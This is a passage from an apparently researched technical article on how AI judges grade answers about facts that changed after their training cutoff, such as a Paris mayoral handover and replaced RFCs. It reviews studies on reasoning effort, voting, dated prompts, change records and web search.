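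A judge might build a case for "Anne Hidalgo" in the same way, starting out unsure and ending up confidently and wrongly rejecting "Emmanuel Grégoire". But these models were answering questions, not grading answers, and most of the questions were about settled facts that the training data could have contained. The training data can't include the result of an election held after the cutoff.

### Half-remembered facts

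Some thinking is usually better than none. Zhao and colleagues also compared several models with thinking switched off, or at its minimum, and with a short amount of it. These are the percentages of correct and wrong answers on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct, off | Correct, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
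| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |

GPT-5 gave twice as many correct answers when it reasoned for an average of only 477 tokens. It's not obvious why reasoning should help, since a question about who won an award requires hardly any.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why thinking helps models answer factual questions. One is that the extra computation helps even when the words mean nothing. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then declined.

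The content of the reasoning helps too. Models tend to list related facts, which can lead them to the one they need. When Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini a short list of the facts it had recalled and switched thinking off, it kept most of the benefit. But the model may invent some of the facts it lists. They found that reasoning with invented facts was much more likely to end in a wrong answer.

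The facts a model can recover by thinking depend on what it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored a fact by asking them to complete the original Wikipedia passage, and whether they could recall it by asking about it in four different ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking. Across the models tested, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model couldn't recall without it.

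Longer thinking could help with facts from the thinly covered months before a cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 may have seen some reports of Grégoire's victory without being able to recall them easily. Calderon and colleagues found that this problem is worst for rare facts and that thinking helps a lot with them. However, they left out facts that can change, so their models had no outdated answer competing with the right one. A judge that lists everything it associates with the mayor of Paris will mostly list things about Hidalgo, which might make it more likely to reject Grégoire as the answer.

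Newer results also favour some thinking. On *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark that asks for lists of facts, thinking improved the score of every model tested. The models that used the most extra tokens didn't necessarily gain the most, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy of four models while writing the fewest tokens. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default. An explicit instruction to think step by step improved their recall, though they don't need one for mathematics. A developer could try adding that instruction to a judge's prompt before paying for a much larger thinking budget.

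### Tests on judges

A judge has less to recall than a model answering the same question, because it is given an answer to check. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled with questions that reversed the usual order of a fact, but had no such disadvantage when they only had to recognise the answer among several options. Thinking may therefore help a judge less than it helps a model answering questions.

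In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by using three small Qwen3 models as judges on three benchmarks of paired answers, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9% and used about six times as many tokens. The gains were mostly in mathematics and coding. On knowledge questions they were small, and some judges became less accurate.

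In one example, the two answers disagreed about a multiple-choice question on testing a patient's sense of vibration. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the correct answer, but largely for the poor reason that it was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge relied on its own mistaken belief that a different option, a 128 Hz tuning fork, was right, and chose the other answer. An outdated judge could do the same with an outdated belief.

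Letting the judge decide when to reason didn't work either. When Zhang and colleagues asked each model whether it needed to reason about a comparison, it answered yes more than 99% of the time.

*SLMJury* (2026) varied the budget of small judges between 10 and 8,192 tokens. Longer thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on questions about what a pronoun refers to, where everything the judge needs is in the sentence. But it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 96.0% to 85.5% when that model graded answers to a set of maths problems. The errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct working and a wrong result, because the judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the conclusion.

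A judge could similarly accept an outdated answer that comes with a good explanation. "Anne Hidalgo, who won in 2014 and was re-elected in 2020" contains only true statements about her elections, so a judge that checks each one has little reason to object.

The amount of thinking seems to matter less for more recent judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested several, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on classifying answers by accuracy. They were right 96.5% of the time at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. On the ambiguous cases, where there was plenty of room to improve, the figures were 64.2% and 64.5%.

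A judge of clinical notes gained more from longer thinking. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), high reasoning effort raised the judge's score for detecting omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A system that checked the notes against a list of facts, one at a time, scored 0.786. The single judge reached only 0.699 with high effort and a similar list in its prompt.

None of these tests isolates facts that changed after the judge's cutoff, and splitting results by subject doesn't separate errors caused by missing knowledge from those caused by bad reasoning. Still, thinking fairly consistently helps most when the prompt contains the information the judge needs and the difficulty lies in reasoning through it.

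### Why reasoning can't supply an election result

Longer thinking also has a more basic limit. Suppose two worlds are identical until the end of January 2026, and then Grégoire wins the Paris election in one and Rachida Dati wins it in the other. A developer in each world trains a judge on data that ends in January, so the two judges have identical weights.

Each developer then asks the judge to grade the answer "Emmanuel Grégoire", using the same prompt. A model chooses each piece of text using its weights, the prompt, the text it has written so far and some random numbers. If the random numbers are also the same, both judges will write exactly the same reasoning, however long, and reach the same verdict, which is right in one world and wrong in the other. The reasoning can't depend on who won, because none of its inputs depend on who won.

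Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let A be the correct answer, W the model's weights, T everything the model writes while thinking, and V its final answer, or in this case its verdict. For a given prompt c:

I(A; V | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; W | c)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that the verdict can't contain more information about the correct answer than the reasoning does, and the reasoning can't contain more than the weights do. More thinking can bring the information in the verdict closer to the amount in the weights, but it can't increase that amount.

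They also derive a minimum error rate for questions with m equally likely answers:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(A; W | c) + log 2) ÷ log m

If there are 1,000 possible answers and the weights contain no information about which is right, a model will be wrong at least 90% of the time. For a judge that only chooses between right and wrong, m is 2 and the formula gives a minimum error rate of zero. But the two worlds still show that, without relevant information, the judge can't do better than always giving the verdict more likely to be correct.

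Real judges usually have some information about later events. Training data that ends in January may include opinion polls and campaign reports that suggest which candidates are more likely to win. A search tool adds new information while the judge thinks. Zhao and colleagues found that more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% when the model could search, but made no difference when it couldn't.

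The prompt can also contain information, and a judge's prompt always includes the answer under review. If the graded system has information about who won, its answer will tend to depend on the winner, which gives the judge some evidence of the result but not proof.

### Asking fifteen times

Developers sometimes run a judge several times and take the majority verdict. For an event after the cutoff, this has the same limit as longer thinking, since every run uses the same weights and prompt. It can even increase the error. If a judge wrongly rejects "Emmanuel Grégoire" in 70% of runs, a majority vote over fifteen independent runs will reject it about 95% of the time.

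Voting does work in mathematics. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that a small model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 82.2% to 87.3% with more thinking, then fell to 70.3% as the reasoning grew to about 16,000 tokens. Dividing the same number of tokens among several separate attempts and taking a vote gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one long attempt. The information needed to solve a maths problem is in the question, so independent attempts can converge on the right answer.

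Zhao and colleagues found that voting across fifteen attempts at factual questions left o3-mini's accuracy unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, gaining about four points on SimpleQA. Voting reduced wrong answers for every model they tried, mostly because "I don't know" won the vote. For o3-mini on SimpleQA, this accounted for 79.6% of the reduction.

A developer could treat a split vote as "cannot tell". This would catch a judge that switches between Grégoire and Hidalgo, but not one that picks Hidalgo every time.

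### Working out that an office has changed hands

A judge can still reason about how likely a change is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an office has changed hands since the judge's cutoff. If it has, the graded system gives a new name 80% of the time. If it hasn't, the system gives a new name by mistake 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show what thinking can achieve. Out of 100 such questions:

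| | System gives a new name | System gives the old name |
|---|---|---|
| Office has changed hands | 16 | 4 |
| Office has not changed hands | 4 | 76 |

Of the 20 new names, 16 come from offices that did change hands. So when the judge sees a new name, it should put the chance of a change at 80%, up from 20% before it saw the answer.

A judge that assumes no time has passed since its training cutoff sees zero chance that a fact has changed, so it rejects every new name. Thinking can correct that assumption if the judge knows today's date and has a reasonable idea of its own cutoff. A judge that thinks only a little time has passed will still be too doubtful of a new name. If it puts the chance of a change at 2%, seeing a new name raises that chance to just 25%.

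The result also depends on how often the graded system makes up changes. If it gave a new name by mistake 20% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of a real change would be 50%. The assistants in Search Engine World's test invented no changes, so 5% may be too high for a good system.

But 80% is the chance that somebody new holds the office, not the chance that the name is right. The calculation gives the same result for "Emmanuel Grégoire" and "Rachida Dati", though at most one of them can be mayor. If nine out of ten new names given after a real change are correct, the chance that this one is correct is 72%. The judge can't work out whether it is correct by thinking longer.

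A pairwise judge has a harder task. If one system gives the old name and another, working independently, gives a new one, the chance of a change is about 46%. It would be 80% given the new name alone, but the old name is evidence against a change.

Scheduled changes are easier. A judge that knows today's date, and knows that Paris was due to elect Anne Hidalgo's successor in March, might estimate a 98% chance that the mayor has changed. Seeing the answer "Anne Hidalgo" would lower that only to 91%, so the judge should reject the answer as probably outdated. Thinking can prevent a false acceptance even when the judge doesn't know who won.

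Longer thinking would not have helped with the capture of Maduro, which was not a scheduled event. It also depends on the judge accepting the date as real. Gemini 3 had the correct date in its prompt but treated it as part of a fictional scenario.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge that can't tell whether a name is right can abstain only if its prompt allows it. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used requires the judge to say which of two answers is better, so a judge that correctly concluded it didn't know who the mayor of Paris is would still have to choose one. The prompt also doesn't include the current date.

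Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on whether and how the answer is then checked. In the example above, accepting the new name is wrong 28% of the time. The search that Jiang and colleagues used to recheck answer keys cost about six cents per question and was wrong about 10% of the time. Sending the question to that search would cut the risk of error by about 18 percentage points, so it is worth the money if a wrong verdict costs the developer more than about 33 cents. If nobody checks the answer, abstaining avoids an error but leaves the question without a verdict.

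Models can also abstain too often. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only if they were sure, both declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, and the researchers dropped the instruction for those two models. A judge that abstained this often would leave most answers ungraded. It might work better to allow a verdict of "cannot tell" only where the answer could have changed since the judge's training cutoff, and to require a normal verdict on everything else.

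Longer thinking can undo this remedy, as it did when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned its way to 2005. But Grok-3 mini declined more questions when it thought longer, so a developer can't assume the effect will be the same for every model. A developer can test a judge by running it at two effort levels on some questions whose answers have changed and some whose answers haven't. At a good setting, the judge answers "cannot tell" often on the changed questions and rarely on the stable ones.

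Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. For a judge, the separate counts would show whether a higher effort setting had improved its verdicts or only made it abstain less often, which accuracy alone would not show.

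## Judges given dates and records of what has changed

Developers can use the prompt to give a judge facts it can't work out by thinking longer, such as who won a recent election. The smallest addition is one line with today's date. Developers can also add a few recent facts, or a record of each outdated fact, what replaced it, and when.

### Dates and news in the prompt

Anthropic's *System Prompts* page says the Claude apps already give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. It adds that updates to the apps' system prompts don't apply to the API, which other programs, including most grading scripts, use to call the model.

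A prompt can give the date in very simple wording. The Claude 4 prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison went through on his blog, contains the words "The current date is" and a slot for the date. An older Claude prompt, reproduced in the forum post *What is the Claude system message Anthropic uses?*, also covers news from after the training cutoff. It tells Claude never to imply that such events are "unverified or rumors" or inaccurate, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Maduro. The same instruction might help a closed-book judge, though nobody seems to have tested its effect on verdicts.

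Some prompts also include news. A leaked Claude prompt included the sentence "Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 elections", according to HOLO's *Leaked System Prompt Shows How Anthropic Guides Its LLM* (2025). Daily News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 System Prompt Details Post-Cutoff Export Control Suspension* describes a newer prompt that tells Claude to confirm a suspension that lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. Both reports are second-hand. A developer could add Emmanuel Grégoire's election to a judge's prompt, but a short list covers only the changes that somebody thought to include.

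Some developers also tell the judge how to treat a date. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tests AI agents that handle phone calls, such as flight rebookings. Its judge prompt classifies references to the current date from the agent's system context as "grounded information, NOT hallucination". Without that line, a judge might penalise an agent for correctly stating the date. The instruction solves only that problem, because it contains no information about what has happened since the judge's cutoff.

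*MEMERAG* (2025), a benchmark for testing judges, excludes questions that depend on today's date or current affairs. In pilot runs, its developers found it unclear how to grade an answer to "How old is Yann LeCun?" if the model had used its training date as the present, so they had Llama 3 70B filter out such questions.

### How much a date helps

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a date alone. They asked 67 models about Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which cut the country's 63 provinces to 34, and found knowledge of it in at least 20. Yet when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those models gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding only a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

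The position of the date seems to matter a lot. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and turned reasoning off. Ten of twelve models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the question began with an "as of" date and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

Those two results differ in both the position of the date and the use of reasoning. However, Phan and Nguyen report in a follow-up that most models gave fewer outdated answers when the date was in the question than when the same date was in the system prompt. They planned the follow-up after seeing their main results and ran each question once, so the percentages are rough.

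They also describe an earlier experiment by Hossain and colleagues on office holders, which is closer to the mayor of Paris example. Four models without chat training sometimes favoured a former office holder even though they had some knowledge of the successor. Adding one line with the date corrected 61% to 81% of those cases. In another study they cite, giving models both the date and their training cutoff produced mostly small gains.

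These models were all tested on answering questions, not on grading answers. The results suggest putting the date in the judge's question, as in "As of 7 October 2026, who is the mayor of Paris?", instead of relying on a date at the top of the prompt. This could help a judge that saw reports of Grégoire's victory in training but still defaults to Hidalgo. A judge that saw no such reports could at best answer "cannot tell", and it may reject the date, as Gemini 3 did.

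### Dates that nobody chose

A judge's prompt may contain a date that the developer never wrote. Many open models come with a chat template, which is code that formats the prompt, and some templates insert the computer's current date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested how the inserted date affects responses to questions whose answers don't depend on it.

They ran six small and mid-sized models on four benchmarks, changing only the date. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the items switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Overall scores changed by only about two points because most of the switches cancelled out. According to Phan and Nguyen, *Dating the Model* (2026) found score changes of up to 14 points on questions screened to make sure that none depended on the date.

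Zahran and colleagues report that the date changes AI judges' verdicts too. None of the eleven evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, which use AI judges. A verdict may therefore change from one day to the next even when the relevant facts have not.

They recommend keeping the date in the judge's prompt fixed, logging it and reporting it. For time-sensitive questions, the sensible choice is the day someone last checked the answer key. A team that kept a January 2026 date in its prompt to keep its results comparable would in effect be telling the judge that Hidalgo is still mayor of Paris.

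### Forty-eight replaced documents

A dated record gives a judge much more information than a date alone, because it lists what has changed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests how judges use such a record and what they do when it is incomplete.

Their material comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards and related documents as numbered RFCs. A newer RFC can replace an older one completely, or update part of it and leave it in force. The official index records which of the two happened, so the researchers didn't need anyone to label the answers. They picked 48 replacements and wrote four answers for each:

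| The answer cites | Date in the question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The old document | After its replacement | wrong |
| Its successor | After the replacement | right |
| The old document | Before its replacement | right |
| A different old document, which a newer one has updated but not replaced | After the update | right |

In one of the 48 cases, the question is which document specifies "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" as of 1 October 2026. RFC 6312 came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title, so an answer that cites RFC 6312 is wrong.

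The other three answers show whether a judge is checking dates. A judge that objects to every old document would catch all the outdated citations, but it would also reject the old document on a date when it was still valid. The last row tests for another shortcut, assuming that a newer document on the same subject must be a replacement, just as someone might assume that every election brings in a new mayor.

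The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence from the abstracts that named the other document or said that one had replaced the other, so the judge had to infer the replacement. In some runs, the prompt also included a line from a record giving the cited document's status. The judge got credit for catching an outdated citation only if it gave as its reason that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

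With a correct record, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 outdated citations, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model from Google, caught 47. The judges wrongly reported 6 to 9 of the 48 updated documents as replaced when they had no record, but with it Claude made this mistake only four times and the others never did.

This result suggests the record is useful, but we learn little about the judges from it, because a simple program that looks up each citation in the same record would also catch all 48.

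### When the record has a gap

Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record. For those 24 documents, the line in the prompt now read "in force", although the judge could still read both abstracts. They also tried three other ways of presenting the same damaged record. These are the outdated citations that each judge caught, out of the 24:

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
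|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini lost 22 of its 23 catches. When the researchers instead deleted a different random half of the record, which shared 12 documents with the first, all four judges lost catches again.

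The statement "no replacement recorded" was true, so the judges could hardly have taken it for false, but it helped only slightly, if at all. This matters for any prompt that lists recent changes. If the list includes new presidents and prime ministers but leaves out the mayor of Paris, a judge might conclude that Hidalgo is still in office.

Relying on the record was not unreasonable, since nothing in that version of the prompt suggested that it might have gaps. The bigger problem is that nearly all of the verdicts on the missed citations, including all 23 of Gemini's, did not mention the contradiction. A developer reading them would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

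The judges may have not reported conflicts partly because the reply format had no option for doing so. When Shah and colleagues added one, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 cases, which suggests that it had often detected the problem. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma used it three times and Claude never used it. The option is easy to add to a grading prompt, but it doesn't work for every judge.

These judges followed a false record, while GPT-4o often overruled a false answer key in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The difference may be that the false records were plausible, whereas the keys GPT-4o overruled were mostly absurd. An old technical document could easily still be in force, and an outdated record that names Hidalgo as mayor is just as plausible.

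The study measures only one of the two errors. The record line always described the document that the answer cited, so it was correct whenever the answer cited the successor. Nobody tested a record that still lists Hidalgo against an answer that names Grégoire, the case where a false rejection would occur.

### What a warning costs

Three of the judges recovered most of their lost catches when the line was labelled as an unverified note or when they were warned that the record was incomplete. The improvement was statistically clear for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude also returned to its earlier level, but it had lost only eight catches, too few to be sure of the improvement after correcting for the number of tests. Gemma recovered at most five of its 13 lost catches.

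The false alarms came back too. This table gives the number of updated documents, out of 48, that each judge wrongly reported as replaced:

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The warning seems to have made the first three judges set the record aside and go back to the texts. If they had weighed the record against the texts, the false alarms would probably not have returned in such similar numbers. Some of these false alarms are debatable, since a few of the updates introduce a new version of a protocol, which a reader might well prefer.

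Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how many replacements the record omits. Suppose a team uses GPT-5.5 to grade 100 answers that cite replaced documents and 100 that cite updated documents still in force. At the rates in the study, the warning adds about 17 false alarms. If the record omits 10 of the 100 replacements, the warning helps the judge catch only about six replaced documents it would otherwise miss. If both errors are equally serious, the added catches offset the added false alarms when the record omits about 29 replacements.

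A team could also have a program check the record instead of putting it in the judge's prompt. The program would look up each citation, reject it if the record lists a replacement, and otherwise pass the answer to the judge with only the two texts. Adding up the published results shows that this would have caught 37 of the 48 outdated citations with Gemma, compared with 29 when Gemma got the record and a warning. It would also have raised six false alarms on updated documents instead of one. With the other three judges, the number of outdated citations caught would have barely changed.

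### Could the judges have known already?

The study only partly tests judges with outdated knowledge. The successors all date from 2005 or later, and many are old enough to be in any current model's training data. A few, such as RFC 9907 and RFC 9973, have high numbers that suggest they are recent, so a judge may not have seen them.

In a pilot on 24 of the replacements, Gemini saw only the citation, without either abstract. It objected to all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for only 11. It never made that complaint about the same documents on dates before their replacement. This looks like knowledge of nearly half the replacements, although a judge could also have guessed that an older document was more likely to be out of date.

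If Gemini did know that many, the damaged record probably overrode some of what it had learned in training as well as the texts. A judge whose training data ends before a replacement has even less information to weigh against a faulty record. Shah and colleagues deleted entries at random, but they note that real records often miss recent changes in particular. An outdated judge is also least likely to know about those changes.

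Judges would usually get less help from the texts outside RFCs, too. A new RFC often repeats most of its predecessor's abstract, and the judges seem to have used that resemblance as evidence. When the two titles differed, GPT-5.5 still caught 13 of 15 replacements from the texts alone, but Claude caught seven and Gemma two. A news report about Grégoire's election doesn't look like an older article about Hidalgo's, but it would probably state outright that he had succeeded her, which the edited abstracts did not.

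The test covers only 36 distinct deleted replacements, with one run per prompt, so the differences between the judges are less certain than the drop they all share. An AI assistant from Claude's developer wrote the test software and drafted the paper, but the correct answers came from the official index, and the researchers have published every reply.

Correct records are also hard to find outside the RFC index. Shah and colleagues first tried the test on Indian rooftop-solar rules, for which an AI system had extracted a record of changes from the documents. Their reviewers checked a random sample of 34 entries and found that five described no change. The answer key also failed its quality checks, so they draw no conclusions from how the judges performed in that study.

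### German statutes

A judge can also get the dated information from its reference answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains questions about German laws that had changed. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since January 2025.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded other models' answers, and a legal expert independently graded 192 of them. The two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.751. Agreement was higher, at 0.821, on questions about amendments after November 2024, so this judge appeared to have no trouble with changes after a training cutoff.

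But the judge's prompt contained the question and a reference answer, checked by legal experts, that explained which version of the law applied, so it wasn't grading from memory. The November 2024 date refers to the training cutoffs of the models that answered the questions, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The judge is newer, so some of the amendments may have been in its training data. The result therefore supports giving a judge a good, current reference answer, but it isn't evidence about judges that grade from memory.

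The judge also agreed with the expert less often where an outdated answer was more likely. Agreement was between 0.733 and 0.805 on answers from models that had received the relevant statutes, but between 0.593 and 0.639 when the models had answered from memory or with a web search.

The answering models benefited greatly from dated context. Prior and colleagues built a system that takes the date from the question, discards every version of the law that wasn't in force on that day, and gives the model the most relevant of the remaining sections. Answering from memory, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached a fully correct conclusion on 24% of the questions about recent amendments, compared with 87% when it used one version of this system. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the date filter.

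ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion from memory 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so a model can get the conclusion right by luck. A judge's verdict of right or wrong can also be correct by luck, so it is worth asking for the reasons and checking them too, as Shah and colleagues did.

### When the older answer is right

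Telling outdated judges to prefer the newest information would cause a different error when a question is about the past, such as who was mayor of Paris before the handover.

In the RFC test, the four main judges handled this well. When given both texts, Claude wrongly objected to three of the 48 old documents cited on dates when they were still valid, and the others objected to none. Qwen 2.5 32B, which took part only in the pilot, caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations but also objected to 43 of the 48 that were valid on their date. Adding two worked examples to its prompt cut those 43 errors to five.

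Legal disputes often don't state the relevant date outright, as the RFC questions do, because the applicable law depends on when the important events took place. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued after the country's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021. A court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee from 2016, for example, may still have to use the older law.

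The researchers gave nine models the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claims, and asked which provisions applied. A provision counted only if the model also picked the right version, and missing or extra provisions lowered the score. All nine scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the older law did. Most of their errors came from applying the new code to cases governed by the older law.

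These models had the relevant knowledge. They could tell which law a provision came from at least 88% of the time, and they scored above 80% on questions about the rules for choosing between old and new law. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score on the old-law cases from 2% without reasoning to 24% at high effort, but it made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6.

A short hint often worked better. It told the model to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied retroactively, but not which version to choose. Gemini's score on old-law cases rose from about 14% to about 50%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 24% to 42% at high effort. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose less, from about 2% to between 10% and 13%.

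The models preferred the new law in the Chinese study but the old provinces in the Vietnamese one. The Civil Code had been in force for years, while the Vietnamese reform happened only in 2025, so models may have seen much more text that treats the code as current. The questions may also have contributed, because an old Vietnamese address suggests the old provinces. Neither study tested these explanations.

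An AI judge's prompt should therefore give the date for which the answer has to be correct, which may differ from today's date. Prior and colleagues' filter can find that date when the question contains a single obvious one. In the Chinese cases, several events may fall on either side of a change in the law, and someone has to decide which event sets the relevant date before a dated record can help.

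## Judges that can search the web

If no good dated record exists, a judge with a search tool can look up a current fact, such as who is mayor of Paris, on the day it grades the answer. This works only if the judge runs a search, finds a page that is still correct, and grades by that page rather than by what it learned in training.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a judge grades this answer on 7 October 2026: "The mayor of Paris is Emmanuel Grégoire. He used to be Anne Hidalgo's first deputy."

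The judge first splits the answer into separate claims. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that does this with long factual answers. It pulls out each fact, rewrites it to make sense on its own, and checks it against search results. It would replace "He" in the second sentence with "Emmanuel Grégoire", because a search with only a pronoun would return little of use.

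Next, the judge works out which claims may have become outdated since its training cutoff. Grégoire's time as deputy is in the past, so that claim will stay true, but the claim about the mayor may no longer be true.

When the judge searches, the wording of its query matters. Under one of the checking prompts in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, a query is adequate only if it targets the right entity, time and fact. "Mayor of Paris October 2026" targets all three, but "Anne Hidalgo mayor of Paris" leaves out the time and will mostly bring up pages from her twelve years in office.

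The judge also has to check the date of each page it finds. An article from February 2026 that calls Hidalgo the mayor was correct when it came out, but it doesn't show who is mayor in October. The most useful page is one that reports the handover, because it gives the date the answer changed. If the judge finds only old pages, or recent ones that conflict, its verdict should be "cannot tell".

promptfoo, a program for testing language-model applications, has a feature called a search rubric, which its co-founder describes in a post on the company's site (D'Angelo, in *Real-Time Fact Checking for LLM Outputs*). The developer writes what a correct answer must contain, such as "Names Satya Nadella as the current CEO of Microsoft". A second model with web search checks the answer against the rubric and returns pass or fail, a score between 0 and 1, and a reason. Its instructions are to search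 if the rubric mentions current prices, the latest software version, an election or other news.

The Microsoft rubric also includes the expected answer, Nadella. If he left, the search results would contradict the rubric, and the judge would have to choose between them. promptfoo can reuse saved verdicts to avoid paying for the same search twice. This makes sense during development, but a saved "pass" for "Anne Hidalgo" from early March would have been wrong by April.

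### Measured gains from searching

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) comes closest to testing search-enabled judges on time-sensitive facts. It uses 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, in fields such as sport, finance and medicine. In one task, much like a pointwise judge's, the model was given the date and either a current or an outdated claim, and had to judge whether the claim was accurate.

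The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and six setups of open models. With search, accuracy on these claims rose by 27 to 42 percentage points in every setup. The accuracy figures exclude replies in which the model declined to decide.

That is a large gain, but some outdated claims still got through. One was that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal, which stopped being true on 1 March 2026. When Luna checked the claim in August, it ran a single search that included Chriss's name and covered only PayPal's website. It opened none of the 18 results and called the claim accurate, citing an old article from the site.

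When Luna used its own search tool, it relied on the short previews in the results 53.6% of the time, without opening a page. When Walters and colleagues gave every model the same search results, answers based only on previews were outdated 6.4% of the time across all setups, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, since the weakest, Qwen3-8B, also opened the fewest pages.

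A more direct comparison used about 50 claims about sport. The models either had to find the right Wikipedia page among the search results or had it in the prompt from the start. These are the outdated claims that each model accepted:

| Model | Had to find the page | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

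Gemma did not open a page in any of its 14 failures. In the earlier example with two systems and 1,000 questions, a judge that accepted 28% of outdated answers would cut System A's lead from 52 questions to about 32, even if it never rejected a current answer. A grading script could prevent much of this error by opening the pages itself and pasting their text into the judge's prompt.

Qwen still accepted eight outdated claims when given the page. To see why, Walters and colleagues estimated whether each layer of the model favoured a football player's old club or his new one. In Qwen's failures, the new club led for part of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the end. The page had influenced the calculation, but not enough to outweigh the training data.

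In another task, the model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the full prompt after each page it opened fixed 41 of 157 failures. This would be easy to try with a judge, which may have read several long pages since its instructions.

Findeis and colleagues tested judges on pairs of long factual answers, though not on facts that had changed. They wrote the pairs, put errors into one answer of each, and measured how often a judge preferred the other. A GPT-4o judge with a very short prompt was right 63% of the time, and 81% with their search-based system. But with a more detailed prompt, which told it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time without search and only 80% with the system.

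A better prompt helped nearly as much as search. The model had probably seen many of the facts in those answers during training, and a careful prompt could help it recall them. Prompting is therefore unlikely to come as close to search for events after a judge's cutoff.

Models scored lower on questions about German statutes with open web search than with a well-kept database. Prior and colleagues asked models 115 questions about amendments that came after the models' training cutoffs. Scores for conclusions, reasoning and choice of law ranged from 0.25 to 0.67 with web search and from 0.78 to 0.88 with the researchers' database of dated statutes. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that has to find the law in force on a given day gets the same search results.

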